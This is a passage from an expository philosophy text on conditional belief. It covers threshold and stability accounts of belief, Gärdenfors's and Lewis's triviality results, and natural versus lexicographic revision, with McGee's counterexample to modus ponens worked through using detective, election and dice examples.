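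The second premise also already contains part of the result. In Stalnaker's logic, denying "if P, then A" is equivalent to accepting "if P, then not-A", provided that P is possible. This rule holds at every threshold because Eva defines disbelief in a conditional as disbelief in its consequent given its antecedent. Eva considers one alternative, on which people also disbelieve a conditional when they would suspend judgement about A given P. Eva reasonably rejects it because nobody could then be undecided about a conditional. But someone who follows Lewis in allowing ties between closest worlds could say that denying "if P, then A" sometimes means only that A might be false if P is true, and so would not accept Eva's definition.

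Eva states the Ramsey test in terms of learning P, which gives the wrong answer for Tom and his clever partner. This has little effect on the argument, which uses only conditional probabilities, and we can read those as probabilities on a supposition. The fourth premise is harder to defend. Eva calls a set of norms that people could not be sure of obeying a "cruel game" and admits there is no rigorous proof that rationality isn't such a game.

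Stalnaker's and Adams's logics agree for simple conditionals, so Eva's argument supports both equally well. In a footnote, Eva mistakenly claims that it favours Stalnaker's, on the grounds that Adams's accepts the step from "or" to "if" and rejects modus tollens, the inference from "if P, then A" and not-A to not-P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists modus tollens as valid in Adams's sense and the step from "or" to "if" as invalid.

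### Joining belief to probability

Several philosophers have looked for a rule that derives beliefs from probabilities without producing the lottery paradox. In Leitgeb's stability theory, a proposition is stable if its probability stays above a threshold, such as 1/2, given any evidence consistent with it. If there are finitely many worlds, then for any two stable propositions with probability below 1, one entails the other, so these propositions form a set of spheres like Grove's. On the strictest version of the theory, a person believes the strongest stable proposition and whatever follows from it.

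With a threshold of 1/2, a proposition is stable when each of its worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined. Flaminio and colleagues found the same condition for threshold beliefs. For the fourth detective, "the butler did it" is stable, since 0.58 is greater than 0.42. So is "the butler or the gardener did it", since 0.28 is greater than 0.14. The resulting spheres rank the butler first, the gardener second and the cook third, which is the first detective's order.

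These spheres satisfy all the AGM postulates, but they can lead to different beliefs from those we get by updating the probabilities first. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* gives the example of a ball drawn at random from an urn of four red, three green and three blue balls. No proposition that excludes a colour is stable, so you have no belief about the ball's colour. If you then learn that it isn't green, the spheres leave you undecided between red and blue. But the probability of red has risen to 4/7, so if you apply the stability rule to the new probabilities, you believe that the ball is red.

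Reapplying the rule in this way keeps Preservation and Rational Monotonicity but violates Inclusion. You believe "if the ball isn't green, it is red", but you don't believe the material implication, which here means only that the ball isn't blue. The Or rule also fails. You believe that the ball isn't blue given that it is green, and also given that it isn't green, but you don't believe it without either condition. Such failures are not rare, since for any threshold they occur across a whole region of probability distributions.

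Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed instead that a person sets aside a world if some other world is more than a fixed number of times as probable. If that number is three, the fourth detective sets aside the cook's world, since the butler is about four times as likely to have done it. If she supposes that the butler is innocent, she keeps both the gardener's world and the cook's, since the gardener is only twice as likely as the cook. Supposing P doesn't change the ratios between P-worlds, so this is the earlier definition of B(A | P), with a partial ordering. As with other partial orderings, system P holds, but Preservation and Rational Monotonicity fail.

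Lin and Kelly also showed that, given plausible assumptions, no way of deriving beliefs from probabilities can satisfy all the AGM postulates and make the revised beliefs match those derived after updating the probabilities. *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* includes related theorems against Rational Monotonicity under uncertainty. One has to choose between the Or rule, which Lin and Kelly's proposal keeps, and Rational Monotonicity, which the stability rule keeps.

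Both rules have odd consequences. Goodman and Salow argue that in the coin-flipping case, stability lets you have a belief about the number of flips only if you believe there will be just one. Their example against Lin and Kelly is that you are about to draw a card from a pack that is either ordinary, with probability 0.9, or a trick pack of 52 aces of spades, with probability 0.1. Each combination of the ordinary pack and a particular card has a probability of about 0.017. The trick pack is almost six times as probable as any of these combinations, so with a ratio of three you believe that you have the trick pack, although you are 90% sure that you don't.

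Lin and Kelly could reply that you should ask only which pack you hold, not which card you will draw, but then another example raises a problem. Suppose you hold either an ordinary pack, with probability 1/5, or one of 52 equally likely trick packs, each made up of a different card repeated. The ordinary pack is 13 times as probable as any particular trick pack, so you believe you hold it. But whichever card you draw, the matching trick pack becomes four times as probable as the ordinary one. So you believe the pack is ordinary, and you also believe of each card that if you draw it, the pack is a trick pack.

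Goodman and Salow prefer a rule that lists the possible answers to a question from most to least probable, and rules out an answer when the more probable ones together already reach the threshold. Everything you believe is then highly probable, and you also believe whatever follows from your beliefs. In the coin-flipping case, with a threshold of 0.99, you believe that heads will come up within seven flips. But if you learn that it did, you conclude that it came up within six, because the probability of that rises to just over 0.99. So you believe "if it lands heads within seven flips, it lands heads within six" without believing the corresponding material implication. Since Preservation fails too, believing the conditional and believing the material implication don't guarantee each other in either direction, even when P is open.

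| Account | If you believe A given P, do you always believe P ⊃ A? | If P is open and you believe P ⊃ A, do you always believe A given P? | Do you always believe what follows from your beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility ordering, all worlds comparable | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed threshold | yes | no | no |
| Stability rule, reapplied after updating | no | yes | yes |
| Lin and Kelly's ratio rule, with worlds as answers | yes | no | yes |
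| Goodman and Salow's rule | no | no | yes |

A person's beliefs under these rules can also depend on which question she asks. Suppose you are about to flip a fair coin 100 times. If you ask whether it will land heads more than 90 times, Goodman and Salow's rule lets you believe that it won't. If you ask for the exact sequence of heads and tails, all the answers are equally probable, so the rule doesn't let you believe that. Lin and Kelly's rule gives the same result. Leitgeb's later work also makes belief relative to a question.

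*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* describes exactly, without mentioning probabilities, which changes of belief the stability rule can produce. The description is much more complicated than a plausibility ordering because it needs conditions from the theory of measurement to ensure that some assignment of probabilities fits. Flaminio and colleagues show how a small revision of someone's probabilities can make her threshold beliefs include everything that follows from them.

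### A hundred straws

Conditional probability also differs from the probability that Stalnaker's conditional is true. Edgington, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits James Studd with this type of example. You are about to pick one of 100 straws that look the same to you. Ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if you pick a straw longer than 10 cm, it will be shorter than 15 cm? Only one of the ten longer straws is shorter than 15 cm, so the answer seems to be 0.1, which is the conditional probability.

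For Stalnaker, the conditional is true if the straw is shorter than 15 cm in the closest world where it is longer than 10 cm. Suppose you will in fact pick a 10 cm straw. If closeness depends on length, then in the closest world where you pick a longer straw, you pick the 11 cm one. The conditional is then true in all the worlds where you pick a 10 cm straw, which have a total probability of 0.9, and in the world where you pick the 11 cm straw. Its probability is therefore 0.91, the same as the material implication's.

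To find the conditional probability, we discard the worlds where you pick a 10 cm straw and scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion. To find the probability of Stalnaker's conditional, we instead move their 0.9 probability to the closest worlds where you pick a longer straw, and here all of it goes to the 11 cm straw. Lewis called this imaging.

A plausibility ordering based on these probabilities agrees with the first calculation. It ranks picking a 10 cm straw first, a 20 cm straw second and the 11 cm straw last. So if you suppose that you pick a straw longer than 10 cm, you believe that it will be 20 cm long. As with the Kennedy conditionals, similarity gives a different answer.

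Stalnaker could say that all the worlds with longer straws are equally close. The conditional is then neither true nor false in the worlds where you pick a 10 cm straw, but this doesn't explain why it seems 10% likely. He could also choose closeness to fit the probabilities. The worlds where you pick a 10 cm straw have a total probability of 0.9, and a world with an 11 cm straw would be closest for only a tenth of that. The conditional would then have probability 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. This works for one conditional and one set of probabilities, but Lewis proved that no proposition has a probability equal to Pr(A | P) in every probability distribution.

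## Conditionals as things believed: triviality and nesting

Lewis's result raises the question of what people believe when they believe a conditional. On the plausibility account, they need not believe any extra proposition. B(A | P) describes how a person ranks worlds, and it can hold even if "if P, then A" is neither true nor false. On a rival view, the conditional expresses a proposition, P > A, and a person believes it when it is true in all her live worlds, just as Zoe believes there is a hen in the yard.

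The first detective and her colleague have the same single live world, in which the butler committed the murder. She believes that if he didn't do it, the gardener did, while her colleague believes that if he didn't do it, the cook did. If these conditionals are propositions, both must be true in the butler's world, although they seem to contradict each other. One could try splitting that world in two, according to whether the gardener or the cook was next in line, so that the detectives disagree about a fact. Peter Gärdenfors, one of the three founders of AGM, proved a theorem that rules out this way of treating conditionals.

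### Gärdenfors's theorem

Gärdenfors at first counted the conditionals that a person accepts as ordinary members of her belief set K. The Ramsey test then becomes:

P > A is in K exactly when A is in K*P.

Gärdenfors proved in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986) that someone who meets this condition can obey Preservation and Consistency only in trivial cases, where she is never undecided between three incompatible possibilities.

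The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof that fits the three suspects. To make them logically incompatible, let "the butler did it" mean that he did it alone, and likewise for the others. Suppose a detective's belief set K leaves all three open. We compare three larger belief sets, each of which adds one sentence to K and whatever follows:

- K1 adds "the butler or the gardener did it".
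- K2 adds "the butler or the cook did it".
- K3 adds "the butler did it".

The proof has six steps:

1. K1 leaves open that the butler is innocent. If the detective revises K1 by "the butler didn't do it", Preservation makes her keep "the butler or the gardener did it". So she believes that the gardener did it.
2. By the Ramsey test, K1 contains "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did".
3. By the same reasoning, K2 contains "if the butler didn't do it, the cook did".
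4. "The butler did it" entails both of the added disjunctions, so K3 contains everything in K1 and everything in K2, including the two conditionals.
5. By the Ramsey test, if she revises K3 by "the butler didn't do it", she believes both that the gardener did it and that the cook did.
6. These are incompatible, so her revised beliefs are inconsistent, although the butler could be innocent. This violates Consistency.

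Splitting the butler's world doesn't help. A detective with the beliefs in K1 may not know who was next in line, so in some of her live worlds the butler is guilty and the cook was next. If the conditional had to be true in all her live worlds, she could not accept "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". Yet she should accept it, because she is sure that the butler or the gardener is guilty and leaves open that the butler is innocent.

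The fourth step is the suspicious one. Lindström and Rabinowicz show that it reflects Monotonicity, a general consequence of putting conditionals in belief sets. Under Monotonicity, if one belief set contains everything in another, it still does after we revise both by P. This holds because if A is in the smaller set after the revision, the smaller set already contained P > A, and so did the larger set. A is therefore in the larger set after the revision too.

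Monotonicity is implausible. In *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Lindström imagines someone who believes that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak tree will still stand. She then learns that termites have infested the tree. She need not give up any factual belief (one that contains no conditional), but she will probably give up this conditional.

Plausibility orderings violate Monotonicity in the same way. Here are three orderings that fit the factual beliefs in K1, K2 and K3.

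| Factual beliefs | Butler | Gardener | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The top row is the second detective's ordering and the bottom row is the first detective's. The first detective has the same factual beliefs as someone with the middle ordering, who believes "if the butler didn't do it, the cook did". But the first detective rejects that conditional, because she ranks the gardener above the cook. A person who comes to believe that the butler did it may therefore lose a conditional belief.

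### Keeping conditionals out of K

Levi (1988), in *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test*, argues that K contains only factual beliefs, not conditionals. K determines what the believer treats as a serious possibility. On his view, a conditional has no truth value and expresses a judgement about what is possible after revising K by P. The Ramsey test derives a list of accepted conditionals from each belief set, and a larger belief set need not have a larger list. This blocks the fourth step, while Preservation still holds for K.

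Levi supports this with a version of the problem that contains no conditionals. Zoe has heard clucking but has no opinion about dogs, so she accepts "there might be no dog". When she sees a dog, she stops accepting this, although "there is a dog" was consistent with everything she believed. So if K contained such "might" sentences, Preservation would fail however we treated conditionals. Levi adds that if "there might be no dog" were a true belief, Zoe would replace a truth with what she had considered a falsehood, merely by learning something she had left open. This does not happen if the sentence has no truth value.

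The drawback of Levi's view is that conditionals don't automatically combine with other sentences. If "if P, then A" is not a proposition, we can't explain "if Q, then if P, then A" by revising K and checking whether the inner conditional is among the resulting factual beliefs. Levi provides separate rules for such sentences and doubts that all of them matter much.

Leitgeb (2010), in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, develops a similar idea, that conditionals describe nothing and have only the inferential role the Ramsey test gives them. He builds ranked models in which both the Ramsey test and Preservation hold, and concludes that Gärdenfors was wrong to think we must choose between them. The inferential view suits the plausibility account well, since someone who believes "if P, then A" is prepared to infer A on the supposition that P. But people also deny conditionals, argue about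 them and put them inside other sentences, and a defender of the view has to explain all this without saying that conditionals describe the world.

### Keeping conditionals in K

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Rott defends keeping conditionals in belief sets. He argues that Preservation was a principle about factual beliefs and should not have been extended to languages with nested conditionals. Given a suitable way of revising more than once, some nested conditionals work like "it might be that not-P", which a person accepts exactly when she does not believe P. Someone who comes to believe P must then give them up. So K3 cannot contain everything in K1, because K1 contains a nested conditional that amounts to "the butler might not have done it". Monotonicity still holds, but only because no belief set strictly contains another.

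The drawback of Rott's approach is that "giving up a belief" no longer has its ordinary meaning. Whenever Zoe learns something, even something consistent with what she already believed, some nested conditional drops out of her belief set.

Lindström instead lets conditionals express propositions but makes the proposition depend on the believer's belief state. Lindström therefore rejects the theorem's assumption that "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" expresses the same proposition in K1 and K3. In each of the believer's live worlds, we evaluate the conditional using her own plausibility ordering, so it is true in all of them if B(A | P) holds and in none otherwise. She therefore believes the proposition exactly when she has the conditional belief. When she moves from K1 to K3, she still believes the proposition that the sentence expressed in K1, but the sentence now expresses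 a different one.

This also explains nested conditionals, since a conditional can be part of a longer sentence. But the first detective and her colleague no longer contradict each other when one says that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did, and the other says that the cook did. Each conditional expresses a proposition about worlds as its speaker orders them. Lindström also notes that even Success can fail for such sentences, because after a person adds the proposition a sentence expresses to her beliefs, the same sentence may express something she does not accept.

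### Changing the test or the revision

Other replies change what it takes to accept a conditional. One proposal restricts the Ramsey test to people who have an opinion about everything, and so have just one live world. Anyone else accepts a conditional if it passes the test for each of her live worlds taken separately. Another proposal keeps the test for everyone and gives up Preservation. It replaces AGM revision with update, which moves each live world to the nearest P-worlds and is closely related to Lewis's imaging.

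Both have the same problem as Stalnaker's closest worlds. If the second detective thinks the cook was standing by, she cannot accept "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", even though she is sure one of the two did it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguably none of the restricted versions of the test, which Lindström and Rabinowicz among others have discussed, keeps the appeal of the original.

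Lindström and Rabinowicz think that giving up Preservation makes sense if belief is only high probability, as with the district attorney, but is harder to justify if belief is certainty. If P has a probability above 0, anything with probability 1 still has probability 1 given P, so someone who learns P and adopts these conditional probabilities keeps all her certainties. They cite Lewis's argument that anyone disposed to change her probabilities in some other way would accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that together guaranteed her a loss. They are not sure that this settles the matter, because of cases like the black swans.

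Levi, Leitgeb, Rott and Lindström can all keep B(A | P) unchanged, since each allows a person to accept "if P, then A" exactly when A is true in all her most plausible P-worlds. They disagree about what kind of thing she accepts. The restricted test and update both replace B(A | P), because neither compares all the P-worlds in a single ordering.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis's theorem, from *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), concerns degrees of belief. Adams's Thesis says people should be as confident of "if P, then A" as they are of A given P. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, Lewis remarks that the nicest explanation of the thesis would be that the truth conditions of conditionals guarantee it. There would then be a proposition P > A whose probability always equals Pr(A | P). Lewis argues against this in only a few lines.

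Suppose that "P and A" and "P and not-A" both have positive probability. A is either true or false, so by the ordinary rules of probability,

Pr(P > A) = Pr(P > A | A) × Pr(A) + Pr(P > A | not-A) × Pr(not-A).

Pr(P > A | A) is the probability that a person would give P > A after learning A. We have assumed that this always equals the probability she would then give to A given P, which is 1, since she would be certain of A. Similarly, Pr(P > A | not-A) is 0. The equation becomes

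Pr(P > A) = 1 × Pr(A) + 0 × Pr(not-A) = Pr(A).

Pr(P > A) also equals Pr(A | P), so Pr(A | P) = Pr(A), which means that supposing P can never make A more or less likely. But a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six, and a 1/3 chance if it lands even.

A proposition that has the right probability for the die example can stop having it when we learn something new. "The die lands on one or six" has probability 1/3, the same as the probability of a six given an even number, and it is true if the die lands on six and false if it lands on two or four. But if we learn that the die didn't land on six, the proposition's probability becomes 1/5, because one of the five remaining numbers makes it true, while the probability of a six given an even number drops to 0.

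Sometimes no proposition has the same probability as the conditional, even before we learn anything. Suppose exactly one of the butler, the gardener and the cook is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The probability that the gardener did it, given that the butler didn't, is 1/2. But a proposition is a set of these three worlds, so its probability must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Distinguishing more worlds adds propositions, but it also adds conditional probabilities. The philosopher Alan Hájek proved in 1989 that with finitely many worlds, at least three of which have positive probability, there are always more distinct conditional probabilities than unconditional ones.

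Richard Bradley showed in 2000 that a much weaker assumption also has an implausible consequence. The assumption is that anyone who leaves P open and is certain that A is false should be certain that P > A is false. Suppose P > A were true in some world w where A is false. Someone could divide all her confidence between w and a world where P is true and A is false. She would leave P open and be certain that A is false, yet give P > A some probability, which violates the assumption. So P > A can be true only where A is true. "If the die lands even, it lands on six" would then entail that the die lands on six.

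### Which premise to reject

Lewis's proof assumes that P > A is a proposition and that it stays the same proposition when a person learns something. Adams and Edgington reject this assumption. They hold that being confident of a conditional is being confident of A on the supposition that P, and that this confidence doesn't have to match the probability of any proposition. Conditional belief fits this reply, since B(A | P) is also a relation between A and P rather than belief in a third proposition. The reply has the same drawback as Levi's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the lack of an account of negated, disjoined and nested conditionals as the main limit of Adams's logic.

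The proof also assumes that the equality holds for every rational probability function, including those a person would have after learning A or not-A. Fitelson (2019) argues in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* that this understanding of rational requirements is implausibly strong, and that Lewis later abandoned it in other contexts. If Fitelson is right, the theorem does not refute Adams's Thesis. But we still need to explain the die example, where the probability of "one or six" matches our confidence in the conditional until we learn that the die didn't land on six. Our confidence in the conditional then seems to follow the conditional probability rather than the probability of that proposition.

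Bas van Fraassen found a larger set of possibilities on which the equality holds for simple conditionals. Each possibility is an endless sequence of independent rolls instead of a single roll, and "if the die lands even, it lands on six" is true if the first even number in the sequence is six. The first roll is six with probability 1/6. It is odd with probability 1/2, in which case the conditional has the same probability of being true on the remaining rolls as it had at the start. So the probability x of the conditional satisfies x = 1/6 + x/2, which gives x = 1/3, the probability of a six given an even roll.

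If we learn only that the first roll is not a six, it is odd with probability 3/5, and the conditional has probability 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5 instead of 0. Van Fraassen's construction avoids Lewis's proof because the equality can fail after we learn something like this. To restore it, we have to build a new set of sequences in which no roll is a six.

*Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) follows de Finetti in comparing a conditional to a bet. The conditional has the value 1 if P and A are both true, and 0 if P is true and A is false. If P is false, the bet is off and we get back the price x that we paid. For the die, a fair price again satisfies x = 1/6 + x/2, so x = 1/3. This keeps the equality with conditional probability, avoids triviality and gives a value to nested conditionals. But a conditional is no longer simply true or false, since its value when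 P is false depends on how likely A is given P. Import-export, the principle that "if P, then if Q, then A" is equivalent to "if P and Q, then A", also fails on this account. This blocks Lewis's proof, which relies on the principle to treat the probability of P > A given A as the probability of A given "A and P".

We could say that a conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false, and define a conditional's probability as the probability that it is true, given that it is true or false. This also yields Pr(A | P). But as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, a sentence like "if the die lands even, we win, and if it lands odd, we lose" could then never be true, because one of the antecedents is always false and so one half of the sentence is neither true nor false. We could count an "and" sentence as true when one part is true and the other lacks a truth value. But then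 adding a logical truth to a conditional turns it into a material implication. For example, "the die lands even or it doesn't, and if it lands even, it lands on six" would have probability 2/3, twice the probability of the conditional alone.

### Supposing twice

Nested conditionals raise a further question even for those who deny that conditionals are propositions. To judge "if P, then if Q, then A", we suppose P, then suppose Q, and see whether we believe A. B(A | P) specifies which factual beliefs we have after the first step. The second step depends on how we would then rank all the worlds, which AGM leaves open. Two ways of reordering worlds have received much attention.

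*Natural revision* moves only the most plausible P-worlds to the front and leaves the order otherwise unchanged. According to *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023), the rationale is to change the person's state as little as possible while making her believe P.

*Lexicographic revision* puts every P-world ahead of every world where P is false, and keeps the old order within each group. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and then by their second, just as this method sorts worlds by whether P is true and then by their old rank. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) credits the method to Abhaya Nayak and colleagues.

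The two methods always lead to the same factual beliefs after the first supposition, because both rank the best P-worlds first. They can differ only in where they place the less plausible P-worlds. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) proves that they coincide when all the P-worlds start with the same rank, because every P-world is then among the best.

### The 1980 election

McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, describes the opinion polls before the American presidential election of 1980. The Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and a second Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe both of these:

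- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

Modus ponens leads from these to "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". But they had no reason to believe that, since Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson.

We can represent such a person's beliefs with three worlds and see what happens when she supposes that a Republican wins.

| Winner | Original rank | After natural revision | After lexicographic revision |
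|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anderson | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With natural revision, supposing that a Republican wins changes nothing, because the best world with a Republican winner is Reagan's, which is already the best overall. If she then supposes that Reagan doesn't win, the best remaining world is Carter's. So she rejects "if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" and accepts "if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Carter will", even though Carter is a Democrat.

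Lexicographic revision moves Anderson's world ahead of Carter's. If she then supposes that Reagan doesn't win, the most plausible remaining world is Anderson's, so she accepts the nested conditional, as McGee says she should.

She does not believe "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" on either method. This is an ordinary conditional, so she judges it by her original ordering, in which Carter comes second.

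McGee's other examples concern a fisherman's net and a mine. A creature in the net looks like a large fish and probably is one. If it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. But lungfish are rare, so if it has lungs, it is more likely to be a porpoise. If an ordinary fish has rank 0, a porpoise rank 1 and a lungfish rank 2, the case has the same structure as the election.

In the other example, Uncle Otto digs for gold and silver in his backyard. He will almost certainly find neither, and he is no less likely to find gold than silver. We can give rank 0 to finding nothing and rank 1 each to finding gold and finding silver. We should believe that if he finds no gold, then if he gets rich, it will be from silver. Lexicographic revision gives this result because supposing that he finds no gold moves silver ahead of gold. Natural revision leaves the order unchanged, so once we suppose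 that he gets rich, we no longer have an opinion about which metal he found.

Restrained revision, a method between the two, moves the best P-worlds to the front and otherwise only breaks ties in favour of P-worlds. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) defines all three methods exactly. Restrained revision gives the expected answer in the Uncle Otto example, because gold and silver were tied, but the wrong one in the election example, where Carter was strictly ahead of Anderson.

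### Why natural revision loses the first supposition

The trouble with natural revision is plainer if we reverse the order of the suppositions. Suppose first that Reagan doesn't win. Natural revision moves Carter's world to the front, followed by Reagan's and then Anderson's. Now suppose that a Republican wins. The best such world is Reagan's, so we end up believing that Reagan wins, even though we first supposed that he doesn't and Anderson's world satisfies both suppositions.

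McGee makes a parallel objection to Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals. In the closest world where Reagan loses, Carter comes first and Reagan second. Reagan wins in the world closest to that one where a Republican wins. So Stalnaker's theory implies that if Reagan hadn't won, then if a Republican had won, it would have been Reagan.

Levi saw that revising by P and then by Q may remove P, and suggested that we can require the reasoner to keep P when revising by Q. He allowed that there may be two kinds of nested conditional, one with this requirement and one without, and left it to those who study particular languages to decide which kind people use. McGee's examples suggest that English speakers normally keep the first supposition.

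Natural revision may still describe some cases of learning. If an unreliable source tells me that P, I may come to believe it only slightly and be ready to drop it when something else surprises me. Under lexicographic revision, the opposite extreme, I would sooner accept the least plausible P-world than any world where P is false. Someone who supposes P for the sake of argument treats it this way, even if she would not trust a report that P so completely.

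The difference also affects Rott's reply to Gärdenfors. Suppose a detective has no idea whether a coin in a locked drawer shows heads or tails. Consider the nested conditional "if the butler is innocent or the coin shows heads, then if the butler is innocent or the coin shows tails, the butler is innocent."

With natural revision, this works like "the butler might be innocent". If the detective believes he is guilty, the first supposition only brings forward the worlds where he is guilty and the coin shows heads. Under the second, she considers the worlds where he is guilty and the coin shows tails, which were initially as plausible as the heads worlds, so she rejects the conditional. If she leaves his innocence open, some of her live worlds satisfy both suppositions, and he is innocent in all of them, so she accepts the conditional.

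Under lexicographic revision, every detective who considers his innocence possible accepts this conditional, because the two suppositions together entail that he is innocent. So the conditional serves Rott's purpose only if people sometimes drop their first supposition.

### Import-export

Lexicographic revision makes "if P, then if Q, then A" equivalent to "if P and Q, then A" whenever P and Q can both be true. Supposing P puts all the P-worlds first, in their old order, so the best Q-worlds are then the best worlds where P and Q are both true. We therefore believe A after supposing P and then Q exactly when B(A | P and Q) holds.

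If P and Q are incompatible, the equivalence fails. When we suppose Q, we consider worlds where P is false, and we believe whatever is true in the best Q-worlds. But given "P and Q", which is impossible, we vacuously believe everything. Levi calls this a degenerate case that we can decide as convenience requires. In McGee's own theory, we avoid it by keeping a list of hypotheses. To evaluate a nested conditional, we add P to the list, then add Q, and look at worlds where everything on the list is true. In terms of an ordering, we permanently remove the worlds where P is false.

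Some nested conditionals count against import-export. "If the match lights and it is soaking wet, it lights" is trivially true, but "if the match lights, then if it is soaking wet, it lights" sounds doubtful. Natural revision handles this example better, because the most plausible worlds where the match lights are ones where it is dry. Once we suppose that it is soaking wet, we go back to thinking that it won't light. Adams used conditionals of this form against import-export, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stefan Kaufmann concluded that whether the principle is valid depends on what we assume about causes. In the match example, we seem to consider what getting wet would do to the match, while in the election example we consider only which candidates are left.

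### What happens to modus ponens

McGee concludes that modus ponens is not strictly valid, though the examples give no reason to doubt it for conditionals that contain no other conditionals. Conditional belief, B(A | P), supports modus ponens in these simpler cases, because a person who believes P, and believes A given P, also believes A.

When the consequent is itself a conditional, modus ponens also requires the believer to rank her less plausible worlds as she would after supposing P. With natural revision she always does, because supposing something she already believes leaves her ordering unchanged. Lexicographic revision can change the ordering even then. The voter already believes that a Republican will win, but supposing it still moves Anderson ahead of Carter. So natural revision keeps modus ponens but loses import-export, while lexicographic revision keeps import-export for compatible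 suppositions but loses modus ponens.

McGee proves that any conditional that obeys both principles turns into material implication, given mild assumptions about logic. The main argument takes four steps:

1. "P ⊃ A" and P together entail A.
2. So "if P ⊃ A and P, then A" is a logical truth.
3. By import-export, "if P ⊃ A, then if P, then A" is also a logical truth.
4. By modus ponens, P ⊃ A entails "if P, then A".

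Modus ponens gives the converse entailment, so the two are equivalent. Allan Gibbard had published a similar result in 1980.

For conditional belief, this argument fails at the fourth step, as the first detective's case shows. She ranks the butler, the gardener and the cook at 0, 1 and 2, just as the voter ranks Reagan, Carter and Anderson. She believes "the butler or the cook did it", and by lexicographic revision she also accepts "if the butler or the cook did it, then if the butler didn't do it, the cook did". Yet she rejects "if the butler didn't do it, the cook did". The fourth step fails for the same reason that the step from "or" to "if" failed for her.

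If the voter were certain that a Republican would win, so that Carter won in none of her worlds, she would accept that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. The inference fails because she only believes the premise and would give it up if Reagan lost.

One way to keep modus ponens, which McGee mentions, is to translate "if P, then if Q, then A" into logical notation as "if P and Q, then A". The election argument would then not be an instance of modus ponens, although it looks like one in English. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) argue in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens* that two pragmatic factors, both unrelated to validity, interfere with people's judgements about the argument. Such an explanation also has to cover the lungfish and Uncle Otto examples, which are worded differently but prompt much the same judgement.

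One could also insist that modus ponens preserves truth, even if it does not preserve reasonable belief. McGee replies with an imaginary linguist of the future who has proved that it preserves truth. Looking at the creature in the net, the linguist believes that both premises are true, and can therefore prove that "if it has lungs, it is a lungfish" is true. But the linguist still won't believe that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, and so would believe that the conditional is true without believing the conditional itself. This is awkward only for those who think that conditionals have truth values, and McGee acknowledges this by exempting Adams.

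### Conditionals in the if-clause

A conditional can also occur in the antecedent of another conditional, as in van Fraassen's example: if this vase breaks when dropped on the floor, it breaks when thrown against the wall. Supposing a factual proposition means looking at the worlds where it is true, but if conditionals are not propositions, there are no worlds where they are true.

Levi answers that the antecedent here describes a disposition of the vase, its fragility when dropped. Whether the vase has this disposition is a question of fact, so we can suppose in the usual way that it does. This works for vases, but a conditional like "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" doesn't seem to describe anyone's disposition.

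Such antecedents also cause trouble for import-export. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reagan is ahead and nobody knows whether Carter or Anderson is second. It sounds right that if a Republican will win, and Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't, then both Republicans are in a stronger position than Carter. It sounds worse that if a Republican will win, then if Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't, both Republicans are in a stronger position than Carter. Once we suppose that a Republican will win, it follows that Anderson will win if Reagan doesn't, so the second supposition adds nothing about Anderson's position. Mandelkern accepts import-export only when the inner antecedent contains no conditional.

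Another way to suppose a conditional is to change the ordering itself until B(A | P) holds. Supposing "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" would then mean ranking Anderson's world above Carter's, without changing who is expected to win. *Revision by Conditionals* examines this kind of change, which it says researchers have studied far less than revision by factual propositions. It proposes revising first by the material implication P ⊃ A, then altering the result as little as possible so that the person also has the conditional belief.

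## Whether P must be relevant to A

Under the Ramsey test, a person accepts "if P, then A" when she believes A after supposing P, whether or not P has anything to do with A. Some philosophers and psychologists think this makes conditionals too easy to believe.

If someone already believes A and leaves P open, then by Preservation she keeps A when she supposes P. She therefore believes A given P even if the two are unrelated.

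The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two conditionals from the philosopher Igor Douven, about a coin that someone will toss many times:

- If there is at least one head in the first ten tosses, there is at least one head in the first 100,000.
- If Chelsea wins the Champions League, there is at least one head in the first 100,000 tosses.

The first conditional is sensible and the second is strange. But anyone who thinks the coin is fair believes that 100,000 tosses will include a head. If she leaves open whether Chelsea will win, she therefore believes both conditionals. She also believes that there will be a head if Chelsea doesn't win. Conditional probability does not distinguish the first two conditionals either, since the consequent is certain given the first antecedent and almost certain given the second.

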